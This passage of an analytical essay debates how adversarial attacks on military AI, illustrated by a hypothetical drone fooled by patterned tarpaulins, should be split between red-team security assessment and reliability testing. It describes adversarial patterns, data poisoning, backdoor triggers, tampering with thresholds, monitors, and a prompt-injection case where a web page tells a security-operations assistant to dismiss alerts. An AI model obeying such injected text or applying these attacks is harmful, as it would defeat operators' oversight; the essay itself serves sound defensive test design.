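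Next, the team plans and carries out the attacks and performance tests. Some of the attacks are crude, such as an intruder replacing the saved model file or changing a threshold in a configuration file so that the drone hardly ever reports a truck. Finally, the team traces each result to its effect on the mission and suggests remedies. In the slides, Smith also asks how easy, stealthy and feasible each attack on the model would be.

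The team needs a lot of access for this. Smith and colleagues rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for testing attacks on the model, meaning that the team can't do that part satisfactorily without them. If the owner withholds something, the final report must say what the team could not assess and what risk this leaves. Otherwise, a commander could think the system is strong because the list of weaknesses is short.

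Smith and colleagues rate the operational environment as critical for testing the infrastructure but optional for testing attacks on the model. That is reasonable if they mean only the computers on which the model runs. If they also mean the physical surroundings, the rating looks wrong for an attacker who covers a truck with a tarpaulin, and better suited to one who edits digital images. They offer the method as a starting point, so a later version could correct this.

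### Penetration without a break-in

In penetration testing, a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to show what a real intruder could do. The proof is usually something the tester should not have been able to get, such as administrator rights or a protected file. Using a tarpaulin to mislead an AI system produces no such proof. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) therefore proposes a new criterion, under which an attacker penetrates an AI-enabled system by steering its "AI-governed behavior" so that the system fails an operational objective, provided that the attack is feasible under a stated threat model.

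In this definition, an operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system must preserve in both normal and adversarial conditions. AI-governed behaviour is anything that a learned model materially shapes, such as a classification, a summary or an action. The attacker also needs an influence path, a sequence of steps that is feasible under the threat model and affects this behaviour. The path may begin with a conventional break-in, such as one using a stolen password, or with poisoned data or an object placed in front of a camera.

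Their main example is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up reports on known threats and recommends how serious each incident is. Its objective is to ensure that no high-severity incident is downgraded or closed without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no password and can't alter the model, but the assistant routinely reads text attackers have written, including file names, email headers and web pages. The attacker puts up a web page with instructions for automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows them and the incident drops below the threshold for escalation, the attacker has penetrated the system.

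The proposed test has six steps, which can be applied to the drone:

1. The testers write down an objective precise enough to fail. "The drone should be reliable" won't do, but "the drone must report any convoy of ten or more trucks" might.
2. They identify the behaviour on which the objective depends. This includes the report that reaches the commander as well as the detector's output, because a later check could catch the detector's mistake.
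3. They list what the attacker can influence, such as the truck roofs, the lighting or public pictures that the developers might use for training.
4. They decide in advance what will count as failure, for example a report that omits the convoy.
5. They fly the drone over uncovered trucks to establish a baseline, then repeat the flights with the tarpaulins on.
6. They report the evidence that connects the attacker's action to the failed objective.

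Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider "the model was fooled" too vague to be a finding. A finding has to state the threat model, the objective, what the attacker influenced and how, what the system did, why this violated the objective, how serious the result was and what might fix it. Because a model may behave differently from one run to the next, the finding also has to show that the result is reproducible, so testers record the number of trials, the success rate, the model version and the test conditions. One odd output is weak evidence unless the attack path is clear and the consequence is severe.

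The method allows five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the testers found | Example with the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack violates an objective, repeatedly or with sufficient evidence | Tarpaulins repeatedly keep the convoy out of the report |
| Conditional penetration | The attack works only in certain configurations or conditions | The convoy disappears only when the drone flies high |
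| Behavioural susceptibility | The attack changes the system's behaviour but violates no objective | The model becomes less confident but still reports the trucks |
| Non-security model failure | The system fails, but the testers establish no feasible attack | The drone misses trucks that are muddy from the road |
| No observed penetration | The tested attacks violate no objective | None of the patterns hides the trucks |

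Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that failures without an attack path may belong with quality assurance, but a failure's classification can change. An opponent who learns that mud hides trucks can easily apply it on purpose, and the same failure then becomes a penetration. Security testers who adopt this method would need to see the reliability testers' list of failures, since an attacker could use it too.

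The verdict also depends heavily on the wording of the objective. Suppose an opponent uses tarpaulins to hide a convoy of ten trucks among a thousand vehicles. A drone that must find 90 per cent of all vehicles will still pass, but if it must report every convoy of ten, the hidden convoy is a confirmed penetration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list how to specify objectives as an open research problem, along with how many trials a finding needs and how to score its severity. Their example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the definition but doesn't show that two teams using it would reach the same verdict.

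### Camouflage, skills and failure rates

Under the 2026 definition, an attacker doesn't have to cross a network boundary. Testers ask whether the attacker made the system fail at its job, and covering a truck can do that. Some people will object that this is not a security breach, since armies hid their equipment long before computers existed. But the National Academies committee also assigned physical deception to red teams. Its research agenda for them included an adversary who uses camouflage and concealment without compromising cybersecurity, as well as one who breaks in first.

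DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is paying for a red team that would cover attacks on sensors as well as networks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's answers to bidders, states that the team must consider effects on multiple sensors. The test drone carries both a thermal camera and a colour one, so a printed pattern that hides a truck's shape might leave its warm engine visible. A team that worked only on networks would probably miss this.

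Security testers can include physical deception only if their instructions allow it. A conventional test plan lists computers, accounts and networks. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to specify whether testers may also manipulate sensor inputs or the environment. Without that permission, testers cannot include the tarpaulin, even if everyone agrees that it is a security problem.

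A more practical worry is that cyber teams may not know how to attack a model. Sinha and colleagues drew on a systematic review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers reported a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the wider system or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. Much red-team work is confidential, so published papers are an imperfect guide to practice. However, DARPA has also described a limited ability to assess deployed military AI for adversarial vulnerabilities. That ability was still being developed in February 2026, when *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for techniques and tools.

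The obvious remedy is a mixed team. Smith and colleagues require one, and Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call for multifunctional teams because current AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models. DARPA told a bidder that a team with only offensive cyber skills could compete for SABER, because the program would combine the chosen contractors into one red team. The shortage of specialists is a weak reason to give the work to reliability testers instead, because they would need to hire the same people.

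CISA warns against parallel testing processes for AI, while some critics want separate institutions for AI vulnerabilities, partly because they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. CISA points out that a small change in input can also drastically change how ordinary software behaves. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes.

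The comparison holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them. Engineers can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code, whereas a decade of research has produced little progress against adversarial examples in image classification. Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers also face flaws they can't fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. These engineers block known exploits, make new ones harder to develop and add other layers of defence. For the drone, another layer might be a thermal camera or an analyst who checks roads that look suspiciously empty.

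The hardest objection to answer is that the commander may want to know how often the drone will miss a truck, and a list of vulnerabilities doesn't provide that. Security testers can report a success rate, as the 2026 proposal requires, but that is how often the tarpaulin works when the opponent uses it. The overall miss rate also depends on how many trucks the opponent covers. If the drone finds 93 per cent of uncovered trucks and no covered ones, and the opponent covers a share *q* of the trucks, its detection rate is 0.93 × (1 − *q*). That is 46.5 per cent if half the trucks are covered and zero if all of them are.

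No test can measure *q* in advance, because the opponent chooses it and may change it after seeing how well the first tarpaulins worked. A supporter of security assessment can fairly say that one overall failure rate would mislead the commander, and that it would be more useful to know which patterns work, from what height and at what cost to the opponent. But someone still has to fly the drone over a thousand ordinary trucks to estimate the 93 per cent in the formula, because the red team's baseline flights may be too few to estimate it well.

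## The case for putting adversarial attacks in reliability testing

Supporters of this position think the testers who fly the drone over a thousand ordinary trucks should tie tarpaulins over some of them. An army buys a reconnaissance drone to use against an opponent, and an opponent who knows about the drone will try to hide from it. Interference is therefore a normal condition of use, like dust or haze. A detection rate measured only on trucks that nobody tried to hide doesn't measure how reliably the drone will find trucks that an enemy is hiding.

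*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), starts from the same premise, that "the enemy gets a vote". It treats enemy action as a reason a test's estimate of effectiveness might be wrong in real operations. If that is right, a trial without tarpaulins gives reliability testers a misleading estimate of how well the system will work in operations.

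### Camouflage and decoys

The Pentagon has long tested weapons against opponents who hide and deceive. Its Center for Countermeasures dates from 1972 and has belonged to the operational test office since 1999. The Department of Defense instruction that governs it, *Center for Countermeasures* (2007), defines a countermeasure as any "device, technique, or action" intended to impair the operational effectiveness of weapons and sensors. A tarpaulin printed to defeat a vehicle detector fits that definition, which, unlike the Pentagon's definition of security, doesn't depend on authorisation.

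The Center's older work shows what such a test could look like. In fiscal 2008, according to DOT&E's *The Center for Countermeasures*, the Center evaluated how well two Marine Corps targeting sights supported detecting, recognising and identifying targets in both benign and countermeasure environments. Testers could likewise keep the drone's task the same and change only the conditions, by flying it over bare trucks and then over covered ones.

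Deception tests have also involved human observers. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) studied how objects resembling mobile missile launchers affected people searching radar images for the real ones. When someone asked a defence information centre how to defeat an adversary's AI target recognition, Piner and Motes (2021) treated this as a question about camouflage and deception.

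The comparison has limits, because a tester can judge ordinary camouflage partly by looking at it, while a printed pattern that is obvious to a person may still hide a truck from a model. The Center may not have much practice with such patterns. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)* lists 32 test events in fiscal 2024, including 20 on protecting aircraft and six on directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and describes none of them as an attack on a machine-learning model.

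Years of testing against decoys don't guarantee that the decoys are good. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) examined every intercept test of the main US system for shooting down long-range missiles. The group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons policy, concluded that none had included the realistic decoys and other countermeasures that should be expected in a real attack, even one from North Korea. The tests had therefore not shown that the system would work under realistic conditions.

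### The National Academies' definition of robustness

The National Academies committee defined robustness as a software component's ability to "meet mission requirements with variations in the operational environment", and noted in a footnote that these include both adversarial and non-adversarial variations. Testers measure robustness by checking whether the component still meets its requirements when they disturb the environment beyond the conditions for which engineers configured and trained it. They might change the weather or the background, add noise or introduce new objects.

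The committee compared adversarial testing with stress-testing hardware to find its performance envelope, the range of conditions in which it works. Testers can then tell operators where that range ends. A drone crew might learn that the detector works in light haze at any height but finds covered trucks only when the drone flies low. The crew can use both facts in the same way, even though an opponent causes only the second problem.

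The committee also thought that the Air Force's existing tests, which compare a system with its requirements, can uncover the effects of an attack that pushes performance below the acceptable range. If poisoned training data lowers the drone's detection rate below the required 90 per cent, the drone fails the test, even if nobody suspects an attack. This is an advantage over the security method of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, in which testers must show that an attack is feasible before recording a penetration.

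The method works only if the attack is present during the test and large enough to affect the score. The committee also warned that an adversary who manipulates the test data could keep important scenarios out of the test.

The committee conceded that testing for backdoors is limited because testers can't try every possible trigger. It therefore wanted engineers to make such attacks hard to carry out and to add a monitor, software that detects falling performance in the fielded model. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack, make the model fail and check that the monitor detected the failure. The committee suggested monitors for attacks meant to degrade overall performance. Such a monitor would probably miss a backdoor that hides only trucks with an orange square on the bonnet, because the drone's other reports would look normal.

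### Influence over the decision to buy

Putting attacks in reliability testing can also give the results more influence over whether a system is bought. Performance testers hold the independent test data, choose the measures and report whether the system met its requirements. US law requires operational testing before a weapon goes into mass production, as POGO, a government watchdog group, points out. If covered trucks count towards the drone's required detection rate, failing to detect them can make it miss the requirement. If the result appears only in a separate security report, officials may treat it as one more risk to accept and buy the drone anyway.

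This argument somewhat overstates the testers' power. They report their findings, but other officials decide whether to buy. According to Scanlon, staff at the operational test office warned that the armed services could use rapid prototyping routes to sidestep legally required operational and live-fire tests. Testers may also lack the means to do the work. In January 2025, before the office's staff was cut, Bertuca reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

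Having the test data doesn't give testers access to the model. Porter and colleagues wanted testers to have rights to a system's decision-making software and the data it generates, because companies' proprietary claims had already kept testers from seeing how several systems worked. The Pentagon's 2024 manual should now give testers some of this access.

IDA's work only partly supports this position. Porter and colleagues discuss attacks in their chapter on evaluating performance, but they classify adversarial machine learning as a cybersecurity issue. One of their examples is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistakes for a gun, an attack that doesn't require breaking into the system. They classify physical and electronic attacks as "traditional adversarial interference", and finding tactics that reliably beat a system as "behavioral exploitation". So they agree that attacks affect the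 estimate of effectiveness, but they don't conclude that reliability testers should handle all of them.

An earlier IDA paper, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), gives this position more support. It describes adversarial testing as a way to find the scenarios in which a system is most likely to perform unacceptably. In one version, a learning algorithm controls the simulated environment and acts as a "thinking adversary", choosing conditions that defeat the system. For the drone, the algorithm might find that low sun combined with wet roads causes failures. Testers could use much the same kind of search to find a tarpaulin that causes them.

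### Errors that need no attacker

Some of the best support for treating attacks as ordinary errors comes from researchers who doubted that the attacks were a security problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined studies of defences against small changes to a model's input. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

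The most common example in research on adversarial attacks was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind can also knock signs down, so the car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone is attacking it.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the input wrong. Any model that makes errors is vulnerable to this. Many of the proposed defences increased errors on ordinary images, which made the model more vulnerable. If hardening the drone against tiny changes to pixels reduced its detection rate from 93 per cent to 88, an opponent who did nothing would benefit.

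In their conclusion, which Boing Boing (2019) quoted, they wrote that errors found by adversaries "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". They wanted researchers either to present such work as a contribution to machine learning in general or to study realistic threats. Their criticism doesn't apply to the tarpaulin, because the opponent doesn't care whether a person can see the pattern.

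Later work has answered part of the criticism. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) presented evidence that image classifiers' errors under attack and under random noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. This gives reliability testers a reason to study both, at least for small changes to images. Researchers have also moved on to studying systems that have real attackers, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

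Real attackers who use the researchers' methods have been harder to find. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goals. In others, academics attacked a real system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Many research attacks use gradients, calculations that show which changes to an input will most affect the output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still judges such attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can't see inside the model and the systems aren't designed to answer their queries.

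### Attacks without a stable frequency

The opponent's freedom to choose how many trucks to cover is a problem for reliability testers. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows why. Its method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust the model is in each and weights the results by the operational profile. This gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. The method suits fog well because weather records can supply the weights, but no such records exist for tarpaulins.

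*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that testers look for the adversarial examples a system is relatively likely to meet in use, so that they don't waste effort on unrealistic ones. This is sensible if no opponent is choosing the inputs. But the method directs testers away from inputs it treats as rare, and an opponent may deliberately choose one of those.

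One reply is that testers often don't need to know exactly how often attackers are present. Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues but dissented from part of it, argued that it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In one comparison in the paper, a particular defended model was a better choice than an undefended one if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

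The same reasoning applies to the drone. Suppose the existing model finds 93 per cent of uncovered trucks and no covered ones, while a hardened model finds 90 per cent of uncovered trucks and 57 per cent of covered ones. The two models find the same number of trucks if the opponent covers 5 per cent of them, and the hardened model finds more if the opponent covers a larger share. An intelligence officer may not know whether the opponent will cover 20 per cent or 60 per cent, but can still be confident that the share will exceed 5 per cent.

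The threshold is only as reliable as the attack used to calculate it. Goodfellow's figure assumed one type of small change to images and one ten-step algorithm for finding such changes. If a more skilled opponent made a tarpaulin that hid trucks from both of the drone's models, the hardened model would lose its advantage. Haugh and colleagues also wanted testers to estimate how likely the conditions that expose a weakness are, since users can accept a system that fails only in heavy rain below −40°C.

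### Averages that hide a failure

A combined score can hide ten missed trucks among a thousand. Supporters of this position can reply that testers should report detection rates for covered and uncovered trucks separately, as the Center for Countermeasures did with benign and countermeasure conditions. The drone might have to find 90 per cent of uncovered trucks and 70 per cent of covered ones. A drone that found no covered trucks would then fail, however well it did on the rest. But somebody has to write the requirement for covered trucks, as under Directive 3000.09.

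Separate rates are also not enough for rare but severe failures. Haugh and colleagues argue that traditional statistical test designs can't show that such failures are sufficiently unlikely in a system with a huge number of possible states. They would concentrate tests where the system seems most likely to fail. This is sensible, but it means reliability testers have to look for weaknesses, much as a red team does, instead of sampling typical conditions.

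### Developers who train for the test

A performance test needs repeatable conditions, so testers may settle on a fixed set of tarpaulins. Developers can then train the model on those patterns and pass. The National Academies committee found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. It had withstood many attacks limited to the small changes it was designed to resist. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, the defence failed every time. When they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

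Porter and colleagues suggested that testers estimate how quickly an adversary could develop a new attack and how quickly their own side could counter it, instead of relying on fixed requirements. Testers would track both times during development, much as they already track reliability growth (the improvement as engineers find and fix faults). They would also check whether attacks made for an old version of the model still work on the new one.

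One of their examples is OpenAI Five, an AI system that played the video game Dota 2. In its first game against professionals in 2018, it did well early on, but the players found a way to beat it consistently before the game was over. The next year, a retrained version beat the world champions 2–0, which was about as hard a fixed test as anyone could have set. But when OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, some players worked out how to win consistently.

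For the drone, testers could give a skilled team access to the model and time how long it takes to make a tarpaulin that works, then time how long the developers take to retrain the model, check it and return it to service. If the attack takes ten days and the fix takes sixty, covered trucks will be safe from the drone for most of the war. Porter and colleagues expected attackers to be faster, because defenders must check after every change that the system still does everything else it should. They therefore proposed a separate layer of software to detect attacks, which engineers could update without altering the tested model.

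## The case for requiring both

Timing how long a skilled team needs to make a working tarpaulin is red-team work, even if reliability testers do the timing. Supporters of a double requirement think such overlaps are unavoidable, because any attack on the drone raises two questions, and answering one doesn't answer the other. Security assessors determine whether an opponent can cause the failure and what that would take, and reliability testers determine whether the mission still succeeds if the failure happens.

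### Two drones with opposite results

Suppose the red team finds that making a working tarpaulin requires a stolen copy of the model and two months of effort. The developers guard the model well, so the assessors judge the risk acceptable and the drone passes.

The reliability testers then use the red team's tarpaulins to cover two trucks in a convoy of ten. The drone's software reports a convoy only when it finds at least eight trucks together. If the drone has a 93 per cent chance of finding each uncovered truck, independently of the others, it reports a fully uncovered convoy about 97 per cent of the time. With two trucks hidden, it must find all eight that remain, and the rate falls to 0.93⁸, or about 56 per cent. With three hidden, only seven trucks remain, too few for the software to report a convoy. The drone has passed its security assessment but would fail its mission if an opponent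 stole the model. Lowering the threshold to five trucks would raise the rate with two trucks hidden to above 99 per cent, but the red team had no reason to examine it.

A second drone has a colour camera that an opponent can easily fool by designing an adversarial pattern on a public model and printing it in an afternoon. The pattern hides every truck from that camera, so the drone fails its security assessment. But the drone also has a thermal camera. When testers cover all ten trucks with the pattern and fly the full mission, the thermal camera detects the convoy's warm engines on nearly every flight, and the drone passes its reliability test. The buyer still learns from the red team's finding that the drone depends on its thermal camera and that nobody should remove it to save weight.

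The first drone's mission result was easy to calculate because its software follows a simple rule and no person checks the output. Most systems are harder to predict, since an analyst might notice that a busy road looks empty, or might trust the drone and move on. The National Academies committee found that the impact of adversarial attacks on people working with AI "has not been well understood", so testers have to run the mission to find out how an attack changes the result.

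### Attacks that fall between two offices

Separate offices can each assume that the other has dealt with an attack. *Cyber Testing* (Standard, 2021), a set of slides from the Pentagon's developmental test office, documents this habit in ordinary cyber testing. It lists excuses that operational test agencies heard from programmes in about 2017 and 2018. Some programmes argued that they had done enough testing because they already had an authority to operate, the official permission that follows a security review. Others said that they inherited their cybersecurity, or that the work wasn't in their test plan. But red teams in operational tests kept showing that systems with an authority to operate were vulnerable, typically to low-level tactics.

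The slides don't show how often each excuse came up. The first should now be harder to use because, according to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's new manual on cyber developmental testing requires programmes both to obtain the authorisation decision and to carry out cyber validation before operational reviews.

The best-documented failure of this kind happened at a Saudi refinery and did not involve AI. In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton on the refinery's safety controllers, the computers that shut equipment down before conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes what followed. On 2 June the attackers accidentally shut down one controller. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week, which gave the attackers two more months in the network. On 4 August six controllers shut down. The refinery lost another ten days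 and about $938,000 in revenue.

Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, had examined the June one in its laboratory, found no fault and sent the parts back. It told Dark Reading (*Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, 2019) that it could analyse only whether the equipment was "working correctly within their safety function". The company's reliability finding was correct, but the attackers were still inside the network at the time. An outside security executive told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team was responsible for making sure security controls worked.

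Schneider offers a fair defence, saying that the customer hadn't suspected an attack and that the controller's memory was cleared when it lost power. But there were clues elsewhere. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the attack before the August shutdown and rated 14 of them highly perceivable. The case is only indirect evidence about tests before a purchase, because it concerns an investigation after a breakdown.

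Something similar could happen to the drone. In slides for the ARLIS panel, Zacharias warned that an attacker can tune a conventional cyberattack to have a subtle effect on performance. An intruder might raise the detection threshold slightly, bringing the drone from 93 per cent to 88. To the reliability testers, this would look like a slightly disappointing model, and the cyber testers would miss it if they were looking for crashes and stolen files.

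No public case shows a fielded AI system failing because security and reliability testers each left an attack for the other to test. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety, because DARPA has described the ability to assess deployed military AI as limited. For now, the argument that attacks could go untested rests on analogy and on signs that responsibility is unsettled. At a 2022 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Shanahan said the Air Force still had to establish "who owns what part" of the problem.

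### What testing against jamming has cost

Weapons testers have faced a similar problem with radio jamming. When DOT&E (2014) told test agencies to include cyber threats, it justified this by comparing them to electronic warfare, which operational tests had represented "for decades".

DoD's 2024 manual on survivability testing provides for both cooperative and adversarial tests. In cooperative tests, engineers work with the system's owner to find weaknesses, such as a radio's susceptibility to certain kinds of interference. In adversarial tests, a unit carries out its mission while testers play the opponent, and the test agency must try to degrade critical functions using known vulnerabilities. A jammer that silences a radio on the bench might do little harm in the field if the crew has a second radio.

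Testing against jamming has been expensive. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Science and Technology*, a budget document, shows $417.8 million for electronic-warfare test technology in fiscal 2023 and $105.1 million in 2024, with about $40 million a year planned from 2026. These figures cover only test technology, so they understate what programmes spend on the testing itself.

The spending hasn't produced complete answers either. DOT&E has reported that open-air ranges lack adequate instruments to record the many radio signals in a test, which often limits what testers can conclude. Its concerns for fiscal 2015 included a shortage of cyber red-team personnel and the F-35's electronic-warfare test resources. Three years later, its *Test and Evaluation Resources* still listed cyber-testing personnel and electronic-warfare resources as concerns.

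A set of printed tarpaulins should be far cheaper than a jamming range. But a jammer may be useful against many radios for years, while a printed pattern may stop working when the developers retrain the model. Testers would then have to pay for new patterns with each major update.

### Safety and security in factories and railways

Engineers who build industrial control systems have tried to combine safety analysis and security analysis, which developed separately. According to Control Design's *Safety vs. security* (2024), safety analysts work from how severe and how likely an accident is, while security analysts assume that somebody will get in. The IEC 61508 family of standards covers safety, and the IEC 62443 family covers security. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) gives guidance on using them together, and IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional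 safety and security for IACS* (2020) is meant to prevent conflicts between them over a system's life.

In a mailing-list exchange, *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures* (2019), Peter Ladkin wrote that some members of a standards group believed safety and cybersecurity evaluations should have nothing to do with each other. Peter Bishop replied that he had run into the same view.

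The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, which Bishop later helped write for NPSA, Britain's protective-security agency, takes the opposite position. Railway suppliers are expected to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a product is adequately safe. The code describes a safety case that ignores security as "incomplete and unconvincing". It is guidance, though, and it leaves out security problems that don't directly affect safety, such as privacy. A military version with the same limit would not cover an opponent who copies the drone's model without disturbing a flight.

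It is unclear whether joint safety and security work saves money. In *Will safety-security co-engineering pay off?*, Urretavizcaya, Martinez and colleagues (2021) applied a cost model to two industrial projects, one in space and one in medical devices. In simulations, joint practices improved quality in both projects but raised costs in one and lowered them in the other. The researchers warned against generalising from either. In *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains*, Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico (2023) reviewed work on nuclear plants, cars and railways and found no practical confirmation that a joint approach reduces effort or cost.

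Combining the two can also create work. Yoshinaga (2022), in *Study for the Compatibility of Both Cybersecurity and Functional Safety Standards*, discusses problems in railway signalling that arise because the standards overlap in scope and assume life cycles of different lengths. The drone would have this problem too, since its airframe might last twenty years and an opponent could have a new tarpaulin in two weeks.

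These precedents support the claim that people can do both kinds of analysis on one system, though not necessarily cheaply.

### Objections to a double requirement

Requiring both need not double the cost, although programme managers will object that it would. Much of the expense is in aircraft, crews and range time, which the two teams can share. The saving is only partial, because a red team wants to try many patterns a few times each, while reliability testers want to repeat a few patterns many times. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone reports at least 90 per cent of covered convoys, the testers need 29 flights in a row without a miss.

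Requiring both wouldn't double the need for specialists, who are scarcer than aircraft. Only designing the adversarial patterns on the tarpaulins takes rare skills, so one red team could supply patterns to several groups of reliability testers, who would just fly over them. Jacob Martinez of the Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron told the National Academies workshop that industry pays AI experts more than he can, and he suggested taking on interns and training them for two or three years.

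The two example drones had opposite results, but the security and reliability teams didn't contradict each other in either case. Disagreements about remedies are more difficult. After an opponent finds a new pattern, the reliability team may want a retrained model in the field within days, while the security team wants time to check the new training data for poisoning. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, classify the common conflicts between safety and cybersecurity and suggest resolving them through defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. For the drone, a thermal camera might give the security team enough time to check the data properly. NPSA wants organisations to record each conflict, the decision and the reasons for it, which won't settle the disagreement but will let people find out later who decided what.

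Shared duties can also leave nobody responsible, which would recreate the gap that requiring both is meant to close. Martinez told the workshop that the end user ultimately assumes the risk. That seems unfair to an infantry unit, which can't inspect the drone's training data. NPSA's code makes one board member responsible for defining the programme of work and one senior manager responsible for carrying it out. In a drone programme, the programme manager could have the same duty, and officials could refuse to consider the drone for fielding until they had both results.

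### Three ways to organise the work

The most thorough arrangement is two independent tests, in which each team makes its own tarpaulins and flies its own missions. If one team's pattern is poor, the other's may be better. Running two tests is also the most expensive option and needs two sets of specialists. Even then, both test plans could leave out tarpaulins unless somebody compares the plans.

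Having a single owner with mandatory input from the other team is cheaper and makes it clear who is accountable. The rail code works roughly this way, with security evidence feeding into a safety case. But the owner may treat the other team's question as a formality. NPSA warns that people who oversee safety may not be competent in security, and a cyber team that owned the drone's tests might be just as weak on sample sizes. The other team therefore needs the right to submit its objections, in its own words, to whoever approves the drone.

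In the third arrangement, the teams share a test event and write two reports. DoD already does much of this for cyberattacks. Operational testers evaluate the effect on the mission, and the results of cyber tests also go into the security assessment report and to the officials who grant the authority to operate. In the drone example, the red team would make the tarpaulins and decide which trucks to cover, and an ordinary crew would fly the drone. One report would explain how the attack works and what resources the opponent would need. The other would give the share of convoys reported to the commander, with and without tarpaulins. The tarpaulin pattern should stay out of the more widely read report, since an opponent could copy it.

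The shared event is probably the best default for a system like the drone, because it needs fewer flights and still answers each question. A small programme that can't staff two teams may have to settle for a single owner. Unlike independent tests, the shared event makes both reports depend on the same tarpaulins. If the red team first sees the model a week before the flights, it may bring an ineffective pattern, and both reports will then make the drone look better than it is.

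## The case for testing only attacks an adversary could carry out

A red team with a copy of the drone's model can try attacks that an opponent could hardly ever use in the field. For example, it can change individual pixels in the video, which an opponent could do only after getting into the camera, the data link or the processor. Supporters of this position think a programme should use no test flights on such attacks, in either security assessment or reliability testing. They would first limit what an opponent can reach, then write a threat model, as security testers already do, and test only the attacks that fit it.

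Testing only attacks an adversary could carry out would leave much less to test, which matters because so few people can design a good adversarial tarpaulin. But it relies heavily on somebody's judgment of what an adversary can do.

### Finding 5-1

The main support for this position in US defence testing is Finding 5-1 of the National Academies report. The committee found that existing research considers attacks requiring "unimpeded access to an underlying AI model", which it judged unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. It based this judgement on ordinary protections such as network defences, authentication, safeguards for stored and transmitted data, and request rate limits. It wanted testers to distinguish practical attacks by "near-peer adversaries" from impractical academic ones.

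Later in the same chapter, the committee conceded that some attacks don't need this access. An opponent can change the scene in front of the sensor, or learn about the model from its outputs. Even an attack that requires full access may succeed, because one developed on a more accessible model can transfer to the real target, as in the Army's face-recognition trial.

The concession weakens the finding considerably, because an opponent needs access both to design an attack and to deliver it. Ordinary protections can stop an opponent from sending altered pixels through a network, but not from laying a patterned tarpaulin on the road for the drone to photograph. Keeping the model secret makes the tarpaulin harder to design, but the opponent can use a substitute model or recover a crashed drone. Finding 5-1 is therefore a good reason to skip testing attacks on the drone's video feed, but not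 to skip testing printed patterns.

The finding also depends on the protections working. The committee acknowledged that Air Force testers can't test for every possible breach of an AI model, and a near-peer adversary is the opponent most likely to find one they missed. The committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, presumably ones the Air Force would keep hidden until a war so that nobody could practise attacking them.

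### The stop sign

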